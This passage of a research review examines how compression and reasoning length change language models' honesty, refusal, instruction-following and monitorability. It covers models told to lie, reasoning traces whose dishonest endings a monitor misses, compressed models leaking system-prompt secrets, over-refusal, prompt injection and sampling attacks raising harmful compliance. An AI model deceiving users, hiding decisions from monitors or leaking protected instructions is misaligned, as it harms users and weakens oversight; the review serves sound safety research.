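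The two 2x8 builds scored at or barely above chance on statements containing "not". (The paper's text attributes the collapse in Llama 3.1 8B to the 1x16 build, but its table shows it in the 2x8 build.) Accuracy this close to chance looks like lost ability, not dishonesty. The 2-bit build of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B lost at most four points on the four kinds of statement in the table.

Losses were also small at 4 bits on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice score fell from 58.7 to about 56.5 in both 4-bit builds, and to 51.7 and 49.5 in the 2-bit builds. Compression can damage reasoning well before it damages truthfulness. In Kurt's comparison of 13 GGUF builds of the same model, even the smallest 3-bit file lost less than a point on TruthfulQA, though it lost nine on grade-school math.

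Fu and colleagues narrowed the gap between the weaker 2-bit build and the original model with DoLa, which chooses each token by contrasting the predictions of different layers. DoLa raised the 2-bit build's score from 49.5 to 64.0 and the original's from 58.7 to 66.5.

### Instructions to lie

The same researchers placed an instruction before each statement, telling the model, for example, that it was a dishonest assistant that always lies. They tried six versions each of honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. The deceptive ones often made models give false labels, and small changes in wording had a large effect. Fu and colleagues describe quantized models as very susceptible to these prompts, but the full-precision models were susceptible too, so the result isn't evidence that quantization makes a model less honest.

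They also tested whether the models still held the correct answer internally. They trained a simple classifier on five topics to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activity just before it answered, then tested it on a sixth. In the upper layers of both Llama 3.1 8B and its AWQ build, the classifier was almost always right, even when the prompt told the model to lie. This shows the information was present, but not that the model used it. By another measure, true and false statements were somewhat easier to separate in the original than in the quantized builds.

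Obeying an instruction to lie probably isn't a measure of honesty, because a user who asks for false labels and gets them hasn't been deceived. Suppose the original model gives false labels for 90% of statements when told to lie, and a 2-bit version does so for only 60%. The 2-bit version would look more honest, but it might just be worse at reversing its answers.

To separate the two explanations, the tester could add a control by telling both models to write "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one, without mentioning lies. If the build also obeyed this instruction less often, the change would be in its instruction-following. A better test of honesty would include someone a false answer would mislead. For example, a company's system prompt could tell the model to deny that a product has a known defect, and a customer could then ask about it.

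### Admitting uncertainty

There is much less evidence on admitting uncertainty. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers to the open-ended version of TruthfulQA for truth and informativeness. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. Llama 3.1 8B gave true answers about 60% of the time, and its 4-bit builds did almost the same. Informative answers fell from 27% to about 23% in the 4-bit builds but rose to 44% in one of the 2-bit builds.

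Compression can evidently change how often a model gives a substantive answer. Honesty about uncertainty depends on whether the model holds back on questions it would get wrong, which these scores don't show. A tester could check this by letting both versions abstain and penalizing wrong answers as Nogueira and colleagues did. Their results also suggest that a larger reasoning budget doesn't necessarily make a model more candid about its limits.

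### Honest recommendations after longer reasoning

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) tested whether reasoning changes a model's advice when honesty is costly. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate did. The user can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise. The researchers varied the raise from $1,000 to $100,000. They wrote one set of these dilemmas, DoubleBind, and added similar costs to an existing set, DailyDilemmas.

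Each dilemma had two options, A and B, in random order. To get an immediate answer, the researchers read the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" right after the question. To get a reasoned answer, they told the model to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or for no stated length, and then asked it to decide. They tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

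When the models answered immediately, they favored the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as the downside of honesty grew. Reasoning made them more likely to choose honesty, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. People seem to do the opposite, as Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people more honest.

If this result holds more widely, cutting a model's reasoning could make its advice less honest. But the effect of length did not appear in Gemini 3 Flash, the only commercial model tested. Reasoning made it more honest too, although the choice of low, medium or high reasoning made a negligible difference, possibly because the setting barely changed how much the model reasoned. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 reasoning tokens on average whether the requested limit was 1,024, 4,096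 or 8,192.

A model that tells an employee to give a colleague credit might still hide its own mistake from a user. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what models recommend, not what they would do under pressure. Researchers could test a model's own honesty by giving it a task that it fails, offering a reward for reporting success, and comparing its reports at several reasoning budgets.

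### Whether dishonest answers are less stable

Yuan and colleagues propose that reasoning makes models more honest because dishonest answers are less stable, so almost any disturbance, including generating more text, tends to move the model toward an honest one. They doubt the more obvious explanation, that reasoning gives the model time to find good arguments for honesty, partly because the reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

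Researchers reworded the dilemmas, sampled new reasoning for the same dilemma, and added random noise to the models' internal activity. With each of these changes, dishonest answers became honest more often than honest answers became dishonest.

Some of this difference would appear in any model that usually recommends honesty. Suppose a model chose at random each time, with an 80% chance of the honest option. A second sample would reverse 80% of its dishonest answers but only 20% of its honest ones, even though neither answer was more stable than the other. Real models don't choose this randomly, but a difference in reversal rates still isn't enough to show that their honest answers are more stable.

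The researchers tested the explanation more directly using pairs of reasoning samples that ended in the same recommendation. They moved gradually from the model's internal state at the end of one sample to its state at the end of the other, and checked whether the model still favored that recommendation at every step. Gemma 3 12B favored it throughout for all 192 honest pairs but only 161 of 192 dishonest pairs. In Qwen3 4B, every pair passed this test until the researchers added noise. At the highest noise level, 90% of honest pairs and 85% of dishonest pairs passed. These results support the explanation clearly in Gemma and weakly in Qwen.

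Yuan and colleagues asked for an answer after each sentence of reasoning and found that a request to deliberate could make a model choose honesty before it had written any reasoning. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the prompt rather than the length of the reasoning, and truncating the reasoning would leave that part in place.

The dilemmas in which reasoning changed a model from dishonesty to honesty also differed between models. When two models were compared, reasoning changed both in, on average, only 17% of the dilemmas where it changed at least one. A tester can't assume that a dilemma that reveals an effect in one model will reveal it in another.

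Quantization might make a model's advice more honest if noise tends to reverse dishonest answers. This needs a direct test, because Kaya's experiments on refusal showed that rounding error from quantization can affect a model differently from random noise of the same size.

### Where longer reasoning does not help

Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models deceive more as they get larger and use more computation to answer. Ri and colleagues compared four models and found that reasoning also tended to make three of them comply more often with harmful requests.

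Kraishan tested seven models on 30 business decisions. Each decision had two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as an arbitrary number or whether the same outcome was described as a gain or a loss. A model was considered biased if the detail changed its choice. Across 12,350 replies, bias did not reliably fall in any model as it used more reasoning tokens, and the reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning.

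Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering did seem to reduce anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward an arbitrary number. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it, but five are too few to rule out chance (*p* = 0.057). These results concern bias rather than dishonesty, so they don't contradict the finding about honest advice, but they make it less likely that the finding reflects a general benefit of thinking longer.

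The requested limits did not reliably predict how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within every limit, averaging 437 tokens at the lowest limit and 620 at the highest. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of replies.

### What short reasoning reveals to a reader

Developers also use a model's written reasoning for oversight. A person or another model reads it for signs that the model is about to do something wrong. Shorter reasoning weakens this oversight only if the omitted text would have been informative.

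Long reasoning can also fail to reveal that a model is about to be dishonest. Yuan and colleagues took equal numbers of Gemma 3 27B reasoning traces that ended in honest and dishonest recommendations, and cut each one off where it revealed the decision. Gemini 3 Flash then tried to predict the decision from the remaining text, which averaged about 1,000 words. It was right for about 97% of the honest traces but only 53% of the dishonest ones.

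The text revealed more than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they call the second figure no better than chance. Gemini mislabeled only 3% of the honest cases, while random guessing would have mislabeled half. Its predictions of dishonesty were therefore right about 95% of the time (53 out of every 56). However, it missed almost half of the dishonest endings, which is a problem for oversight.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested whether models depend on the steps they write. The models had to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one of the written arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the altered arrangement, the model was relying on the written steps. Qwen3 14B's answer followed from the altered arrangement almost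 every time, compared with 18% of the time for the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

When the models had to answer without writing any steps, even the capable ones did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. On such problems, a very short reasoning budget should produce wrong answers rather than correct answers with hidden reasoning. But with only two swaps, Qwen3 14B was right 58% of the time without writing anything. Short reasoning is therefore most likely to leave something out when the model can do the work without writing it down. A model may be able to decide to mislead someone in this way, because that decision needn't take many steps.

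Xin also tested a 4-bit build of Qwen3 4B and found that quantization reduced the share of answers that followed the altered step from 91% to 87%. Quantization also made the model's own steps less accurate, which may account for part of the drop. When Xin counted only problems where those steps were correct, the share still fell from 91% to 88%. This is weak evidence that quantization makes reasoning harder to monitor, because it comes from one build on one artificial task.

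Few studies directly compare long and short reasoning from a reader's point of view. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three ways of training models to be brief and concluded that such training does not always make the reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor.

### Checkable instructions in quantized models

Most of the evidence on instruction-following comes from IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain requirements that a program can check. In Kurt's comparison, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.9, its 8-bit build 78.8, its four 4-bit builds between 77.5 and 80.3, and its smallest 3-bit build 73.9. Another 3-bit build scored 79.1, so the format again mattered as well as the number of bits.

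*LFQ* (2026) reports similarly small losses in 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. Its method adjusts the network's last block so that the quantized model's next-token probabilities match the original's. One set of versions made this way scored within a point of the originals on IFEval.

Results at 2 bits are less consistent. According to *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), Phi-4-mini lost its ability to follow instructions at 2 bits. Adjusting only the codebooks restored it when the prompts used the model's chat format, but not when they were plain text to complete. The instruction-following score of a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 fell only from 28.3 to 24.4. The paper concludes that instruction-following survives at 2 bits in such models, but this one already failed more than 70% of the prompts before the drop, so its score had little room to fall.

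A build can also satisfy simple constraints and still give replies that are judged worse overall. *Quant.npu* (2026), which presents a method for running models on phones, used an automated judge to compare quantized builds of Llama 3.2 3B with the original. A build as good as the original should win half the time. The 8-bit build won 48.8% of comparisons, but the build with 4-bit weights won only 24.8%. A build made with a competing method at the same precision won 9.1%. The judge measured overall preference, so these losses may be unrelated to instruction-following.

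### Losing part of the prompt

Compressing the attention state, which holds what the model has read so far, affects instruction-following more directly. Xu and colleagues quantized this state in Qwen2.5 7B and measured how often the model met every requirement in an IFEval prompt. The pass rate fell from 69.5% to 59.9% at 8 bits and to 16.8% at 6 bits. The same model kept almost all of its refusals under simple 8-bit rounding, so instruction-following appears to have failed first, and an operator who checked only refusals would have missed the damage.

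The net drop at 8 bits was 9.6 points, but 16.1% of prompts changed from pass to fail, so about 6.5% must have changed the other way. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. When Xu and colleagues reran the uncompressed model in a separate session, its pass rate was 64.0%, 5.5 points different from the first run. Such variation is far too small to explain the collapse at 6 bits, but the estimate at 8 bits is uncertain, and both results come from a single model.

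Another way to save memory is to delete the stored state for some tokens. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five methods of choosing what to delete in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. When a prompt contained several instructions, deletion made the models worse at following some of them much sooner than others. A model could completely ignore one instruction while still following most of its prompt.

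They then gave the models a system prompt with two parts, an instruction not to reveal the prompt's instructions and a requirement from IFEval. They compressed only this prompt. Even after heavy compression, the models generally kept meeting the requirement, but they began to reveal their instructions to a user who simply asked. At very high compression, the models revealed less because too little of the text was left to repeat.

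The methods had deleted more of the first instruction than of the second. When the researchers reversed the order, the models kept the secret better but soon stopped meeting the requirement. The results didn't reverse exactly, and they varied with the model and the method. One method, K-Norm, deleted tokens fairly evenly from both instructions but still performed badly because it deleted the wrong tokens within each. Testers therefore need to check every important rule in a system prompt separately, in the order in which the product will use them.

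### When reasoning makes instructions harder to follow

A model with reasoning turned off uses much less compute, and on some instructions it also does better. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models and four Hunyuan models, from the Chinese company Tencent, on IFEval with thinking on and off. The weights and task prompts were the same each time. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of prompts where the reply met every requirement, and the last two give the percentage that changed when thinking was on:

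| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.0 | 70.6 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.1 | 73.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2 | 73.9 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | 48.1 | 49.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Hunyuan 4B | 61.4 | 64.7 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 63.4 | 63.4 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
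| Hunyuan A13B | 71.0 | 72.5 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

The averages barely moved, but results changed on 10% to 24% of prompts. In Qwen3, thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on requirements that involve counting or organizing the whole reply, but lowered it by 8.5 points on requirements about exact form, which one stray word or punctuation mark can violate.

Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so a difference between them in Qwen3 is partly due to how he chose them. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test because he kept the groups the same. All four improved on the first group, by 11 to 20 points, and got worse on the second, by 5 to 10 points.

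Longer final replies explain much of the loss on exact form, since they give the model more chances to make mistakes. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of replies with similar lengths, the loss in Qwen3 shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. He also found that whether the reasoning discussed a requirement did little to predict whether the reply met it, with a correlation of only about 0.02 for requirements about the whole reply.

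Forcing a model to reason for longer can also make it worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, a 2025 paper on instructions in math problems, made a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model extend its reasoning between two and eight times, and its instruction-following declined. This may be because longer reasoning puts more text between the original instruction and the answer. Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning improved instruction-following but modestly reduced the number of correct answers.

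*When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that reasoning could reduce instruction-following across a set of 15 models. Two of its four proposed remedies would also save compute by having either the model or a separate classifier decide whether a prompt needs reasoning.

These results conflict with the assumption that more computation never makes an answer worse. A smaller reasoning budget might work better for a product that needs an exact output format. The comparisons mostly cover models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and turning thinking off is a bigger change than lowering an effort setting, so the results don't show how current commercial models behave at intermediate effort settings.

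### Conflicting instructions

For safety, it often matters more whether a model obeys the right instruction when two conflict. A company's system prompt should normally take priority over a user's request, which should take priority over text that a tool returns. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured this in 32 model configurations. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user's request in 84.6% of cases, and the user's request over a tool's output in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

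Because models differ so much, a tester has to compare a compressed build with the original version of the same model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user when the user and the system prompt conflicted. Someone who tested only a 4-bit build might blame quantization for behavior the original model already had.

Less reasoning would plausibly make conflicts between instructions harder to resolve. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, a 2025 paper, trains models to reason about which instruction has priority before carrying out the task. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide the process into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which one has priority, and writing a reply that obeys it. A short reasoning budget could interrupt either of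 the first two steps.

More reasoning may not help with the third kind of failure. In one example, the system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction not to reveal it. The model's reasoning included this rule, but the user had asked for the instructions as pseudocode, and the reply contained the secret code. Failures of this kind accounted for most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on the safety tasks.

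The distance between conflicting instructions also matters. When the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English and the user later asked for French, the model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange, but never after eight. The same model detected the conflict almost perfectly when Kariyappa and Suh asked it only to check for conflicts.

Their experiments did not vary the reasoning budget, and few paired tests compare such conflicts at different effort settings or weight precisions. These tests should include prompts without a conflict, as McCauley and colleagues do. If a 4-bit build also follows fewer system rules when the user isn't challenging them, it has become worse at following instructions in general, and its failures on the conflict prompts don't show a specific problem with prioritizing instructions.

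## Experiments that preserve or restore safety under compression

Repairing a compressed model can also help identify what compression damaged. If a model starts refusing again when researchers round one layer more finely, the rounding in that layer probably caused it to stop. Recovery after extra training is weaker evidence about the cause, because training can teach a model to refuse regardless of why it stopped. The clearest results come from repairs to the attention state (the KV cache), where researchers changed only the rounding.

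### Finer scales for the attention state

The attention state consists of many channels, each holding one number per token. In the simplest scheme, all the channels in a layer share one step size. Suppose one channel ranges from -50 to 50, and another, which the model needs for refusal, ranges from -1 to 1. With 4 bits, the shared step size has to be about 7, so every value in the second channel rounds to zero. A separate step size for the second channel would be about 0.14.

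Xu and colleagues use this difference to diagnose each model. At the layer where rounding removes the most refusals, they compare one shared scale with a separate scale for each channel and calculate the Per-Channel Reduction:

PCR = 1 - (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with one scale).

A PCR near 100% means that extreme values in other channels were causing the damage, so finer scales should repair it. A low PCR means that refusal depends on the extreme channels themselves. Finer scales help little in that case, so the suggested repair is to keep the most fragile layers at 16 bits. In some models the damage also spreads across many layers, so repairing one of them isn't enough. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time.

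The table gives the share of refusals to AdvBench's plainly harmful requests that each model lost, with and without a repair:

| Model and precision | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | One scale per 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

The repair that worked for Qwen did little for Gemma, whose own repair did almost nothing for Qwen. This suggests that not just any improvement in precision can restore refusal. Qwen still lost 88.9% of its refusals when two other layers, chosen by how much attention they receive, were kept at 16 bits. This is good evidence that rounding in Qwen's first two layers caused most of its loss.

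The keys are the part of the attention state that determines which earlier tokens matter. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, produced the same pattern. It recovered 97% of the lost refusals in Gemma at 2 bits but only 23% in Qwen. In eight of the nine main models, rounding the keys alone caused at least 76% of the damage.

The diagnosis does not fully determine which repair to use, so a developer would need to try several settings. The written rule recommends combining the two repairs for models with a PCR between 30% and 70%, but the main results for the four such models use only one or the other. Keeping Qwen's first four layers at 16 bits also worked less well than keeping the first two.

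The chosen repair reduced the loss in all nine models, to between 0.2% and 7.6%. It also recovered 97% of lost refusals in OLMo 2 7B, a model from a family not used to develop the method. However, the same team ran that test, and AdvBench contains no disguised requests. The measure also does not capture over-refusal, so a repaired model still needs testing on harmless prompts.

It isn't clear why models differ so much. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) attributes the difference to post-training rather than architecture. Post-training one pretrained model in two ways and comparing the results would test this directly.

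### Keeping chosen weights at higher precision

Researchers have also tried keeping the weights that seem to matter most for safety at 16 bits and rounding the rest. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B with an attack that varies how the model samples its replies. To choose the weights, the researchers multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight affects the model's loss, and kept those with the largest products.

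Under the attack, at the sampling setting where the 4-bit AWQ build did worst, it complied with 42.4% of harmful requests, compared with 25.1% for the original model and 25.0% for the build with the chosen weights protected. AWQ therefore added about 17 percentage points, and protecting those weights removed the whole increase. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues compare the 42.4% with a rate of 0.3% for the original, but they measured that lower rate without the attack.

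Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, choose weights that matter more for safety than for general ability. Their score for each weight is

*I*<sub>safe</sub> - *β* × *I*<sub>general</sub>,

where each *I* is the average squared gradient over 128 examples and *β* is usually 1. The safety examples come from AdvBench and the general ones from ordinary instructions. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, and quantize the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests in MultiJail:

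| Model and language | Original | 4-bit AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |
| Gemma 7B, English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
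| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |

The safety examples used to choose the weights were in English, so the gains extend to other languages. But the protected Llama gave safe replies to 66% of Korean requests, compared with only 15% for the original. Preserving weights can't explain that increase, because it can at best keep the original's behavior. Rounding the other 40% of the weights presumably made the model more cautious, or changed how it answers in Korean and Arabic generally. Counting its refusals of harmless requests in those languages would help show which.

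Al Hakim and colleagues also reimplemented Q-resafe's rule for choosing weights and compared it with their own on Llama 3.1 8B. With 20% of weights protected, Q-resafe's rule led to less harmful compliance on the Do-Not-Answer test (3.4% versus 4.8%), while their own led to less on HEx-PHI (6.7% versus 9.3%).

Ordinary AWQ hadn't made this model less safe on either test, with rates of 6.0% and 9.0%, slightly below the original's. The comparison therefore can't show that either rule identifies the weights that refusal depends on. A more useful test would start with a compressed model that had clearly lost refusals and compare each rule with protecting a random 20% of the weights.

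### Changing the quantizer's objective

Most quantizers try to keep a model's outputs close to the original's, without treating safety separately. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a term for safety. They build on OSTQuant, which transforms the weights *W* and the incoming signals *X* before rounding them:

*WX* = (*WT*)(*T*<sup>-1</sup>*X*).

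The matrix *T* cancels out, so the transformation doesn't change the output before rounding. A good choice of *T* makes the numbers easier to round. Wee and colleagues choose it by minimizing

*L* = *D*(chat, quantized) - *α* × *D*(pretrained, quantized),

where *D* measures how far apart two models' next-token probabilities are. The first term keeps the build close to the safety-trained chat model. The second pushes it away from the pretrained model, which hasn't had safety training, and covers only the 500 tokens on which the chat and pretrained models differ most.

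They quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than quantizing weights alone. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the results were:

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | With the safety term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The new method took 26 minutes to compress Llama 2 7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and it doesn't slow the finished model. The sample text was 128 passages from Wikipedia, so the gains don't come from exposure to similar safety questions.

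Only the gain on Llama 3.1 is large, and it may be partly due to tuning. The reported tests of *α* and token count were run on this same model and benchmark. As *α* rose from 0.1 to 1, the score went from 58.6 to 58.7, 58.1, 60.1 and 59.0, and the main result uses the best of these. SafetyBench also doesn't test whether a model refuses. In a separate test of harmful requests on Qwen2 7B, the new method did better than the other 4-bit methods.

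Wee and colleagues suggest that quantization makes a chat model revert toward its pretrained version. The Llama 3.1 scores fit this idea, since the OSTQuant build scores between the pretrained model (50.3) and the chat model. But general damage also lowers the score, and a simple round-to-nearest build scored 37.5, well below the pretrained model. Removing the second term provides stronger support, since it returned the score to 57.5. Pushing the quantized model away from the pretrained model therefore seems to help, although this doesn't show that ordinary quantization had moved it closer.

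The second term can also do harm, because a compressed model can keep lowering the loss by moving further from the pretrained model. When Wee and colleagues applied the term to the whole vocabulary with *α* = 1, perplexity rose above 69,000. Restricting it to 500 tokens kept perplexity at 8.4.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to restore refusals that a chat model loses when developers train it further on their own data. They train a simple classifier on each layer of the original chat model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. When they quantize the retrained model to 8 bits, they choose the scaling and clipping so that its activations on harmless requests change little, while those on harmful requests move further from the side the classifiers label harmless.

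Tan and colleagues tested their repair on a Llama 2 7B model retrained on data in which 5% of the examples were harmful. The repair took 1.4 GPU hours and lowered the model's harmful score on AdvBench from 40.4 to 7.9, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than a point. Kaya's experiments showed that rounding errors of the same size can move refusal in either direction, and Tan and colleagues appear to have found a way to choose the direction. Their result doesn't show what ordinary quantization damages. An ordinary 8-bit build of the same retrained model would be a useful control.

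### Training after quantization

Q-resafe's main method trains the model after quantization. It gives the same prompts to the original and quantized models, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's replies over its own. It updates only the weights it ranks as most important and rounds the update to the quantized model's low precision. It repeats the ranking during training because the most important weights can change.

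Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights they updated in a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, using ordinary conversations as training data:

| Weights updated | Harmful compliance | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 0 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The Q-resafe paper concludes that identifying safety-critical weights is essential, but the lowest rate came from updating every weight. The "none" row shows only that the build needed some repair. Selecting weights mainly saves time. On a build made with QLoRA, a method that trains a model while its weights are quantized, ordinary preference training reached 2.4% in 3.8 hours, and Q-resafe reached the same rate in 1.2 hours.

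Q-resafe also led to less harmful compliance than the other methods at lower precision. The rate was 5.9% at 3 bits, compared with 25% to 67% for the other methods, and 12.4% at 2 bits, compared with 37% to 82%.

Q-resafe retrains the model, so its success is weak evidence about whether rounding caused the loss of safety. After training on ten harmful examples, the unquantized Llama complied with 50% of harmful requests. The 4-bit build that Q-resafe trained on harmful examples of the same kind complied with 13.5%. In the experiment with ordinary conversations, the repaired build also scored higher than the original on a test of conversation quality (7.1 against 6.65), so the training evidently did more than undo rounding.

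Chen and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, which is a risk when a compressed model learns from the original model's replies. In the pruning experiments by Dhoka and colleagues, retraining on such replies restored refusal but also brought back over-refusal. Extra training also doesn't reliably restore safety after distillation or when reasoning is shortened. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one of three student models became less safe after training only on a safer teacher's simple refusals. Preference training for brevity raised refusal in one Qwen model but not in another.

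### Repair compared with more bits

A repair is worth using only if it works better than spending the same memory on ordinary quantization. Protecting 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4 gives an average of

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight,

before counting the record of which weights are which. An 8-bit build is smaller. In Al Hakim and colleagues' own tests, two 8-bit formats stayed close to the original without any repair. On HEx-PHI, for example, neither changed any model's rate of harmful compliance by more than one point.

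Protecting 40% of the weights takes an average of 8.8 bits per weight, which is more memory than 8-bit quantization uses. Protecting 20% takes only 6.4 bits, but Llama's SafetyBench score then fell to 73.8, below both the original model (76.5) and ordinary 4-bit AWQ (75.9).

The stronger argument for Q-resafe's retrained builds is their size. The 4-bit Llama takes up 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 2.8 for the smallest 4-bit builds, at least 6.0 for the 8-bit ones and 12.6 for the original. Chen and colleagues also found that more bits helped little. Under the sampling attack, AWQ's worst rate was 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4. This finding conflicts with the results from Al Hakim and colleagues and with most other tests of 8-bit builds. Differences in the models, formats and attacks could contribute to the conflict, so a developer should test an ordinary 8-bit build before attempting a repair.

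Whether to keep some layers of the attention state at 16 bits or store the whole state at a higher precision depends on the model. Keeping Qwen2.5 7B's first two layers at 16 bits adds only 7% to the memory of a 4-bit cache and cuts lost refusals to 1.9%. Simple 8-bit rounding preserves almost all refusals but takes about twice the memory, and vLLM's 8-bit floating-point formats preserve fewer. The repair for Phi-3.5-mini keeps 15 layers at 16 bits, which adds 47% to the memory of a 3-bit cache and still leaves 6.9% of refusals lost. An ordinary 4-bit cache would add only about 33% and might make the repair unnecessary, since Xu and colleagues list 3 bits as the precision at which this model's refusals collapse.

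## What developers and outside testers report about deployed systems

Most of the audits and repairs described so far used small open models, whose weights anyone can download and compare. Outsiders can't do this with hosted systems such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, so the main evidence about them comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its safety tests.

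Recent cards contain few results on how refusal or honesty changes with the effort setting. They contain more on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document, web page or program that the model reads. Claude models usually resisted this attack better with reasoning on. But some of the largest differences appeared when a safety filter, rather than the user, switched a request to an older model.

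### Which settings developers test

Developers sometimes test one setting and assume that another behaves the same way. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI used the safety results of the standard reasoning version as a proxy for a version that uses extra computation in parallel. This was reasonable because the underlying model is the same, but the extra computation can change which reply the user gets. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has a separate entry for a similar mode, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It has no Deep Think entry for later Gemini models, although the main models' cards may cover it.

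Developers more often test cheaper models separately. Google DeepMind lists separate model cards for its Flash-Lite models, and xAI (2025) reused the refusal test from its Grok 4 card on the faster Grok 4 Fast.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains some of the most detailed recent figures. The two models share the same weights but have different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next versions. The system card's main refusal test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages and measures how often a reply to a harmful request gives no help toward the harm.

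When customers can turn a model's reasoning (which Anthropic calls "thinking") on or off, Anthropic reports one figure that combines both settings. For Claude Opus 5 that figure is 96.34%. If the two settings count equally, Opus 5 could have scored about 96% in both, or 99% with thinking on and less than 94% with it off. Thinking is always on in Fable 5.1, so its 94.67% comes from a single setting. The difference between the two figures could therefore come from the models themselves, from how much reasoning they did, or from both.

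Anthropic turns thinking off for its bias benchmark in any model that allows it. On questions with enough context to answer, Mythos 5.1 scored 89.9% with thinking and Opus 5 scored 82.1% without it. Some of that gap could come from thinking rather than better training.

Earlier system cards gave more detail on this point. According to the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking raised over-refusal, though the overall rate was only 0.23%.

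Developers report results by effort setting when they measure ability. An Anthropic card for an earlier Claude model has a section on reasoning effort in web research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 corrects the setting at which the model did best at running a simulated business, changing it from "max effort" to "high effort". The refusal tables in the Fable 5.1 card have no column for effort, so they don't show whether refusal stays the same at every level.

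### Refusal and honesty with reasoning on and off

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude did better with reasoning off than on. One test can't establish a general pattern, but the result fits what Ri and colleagues found in most of the open models they tested.

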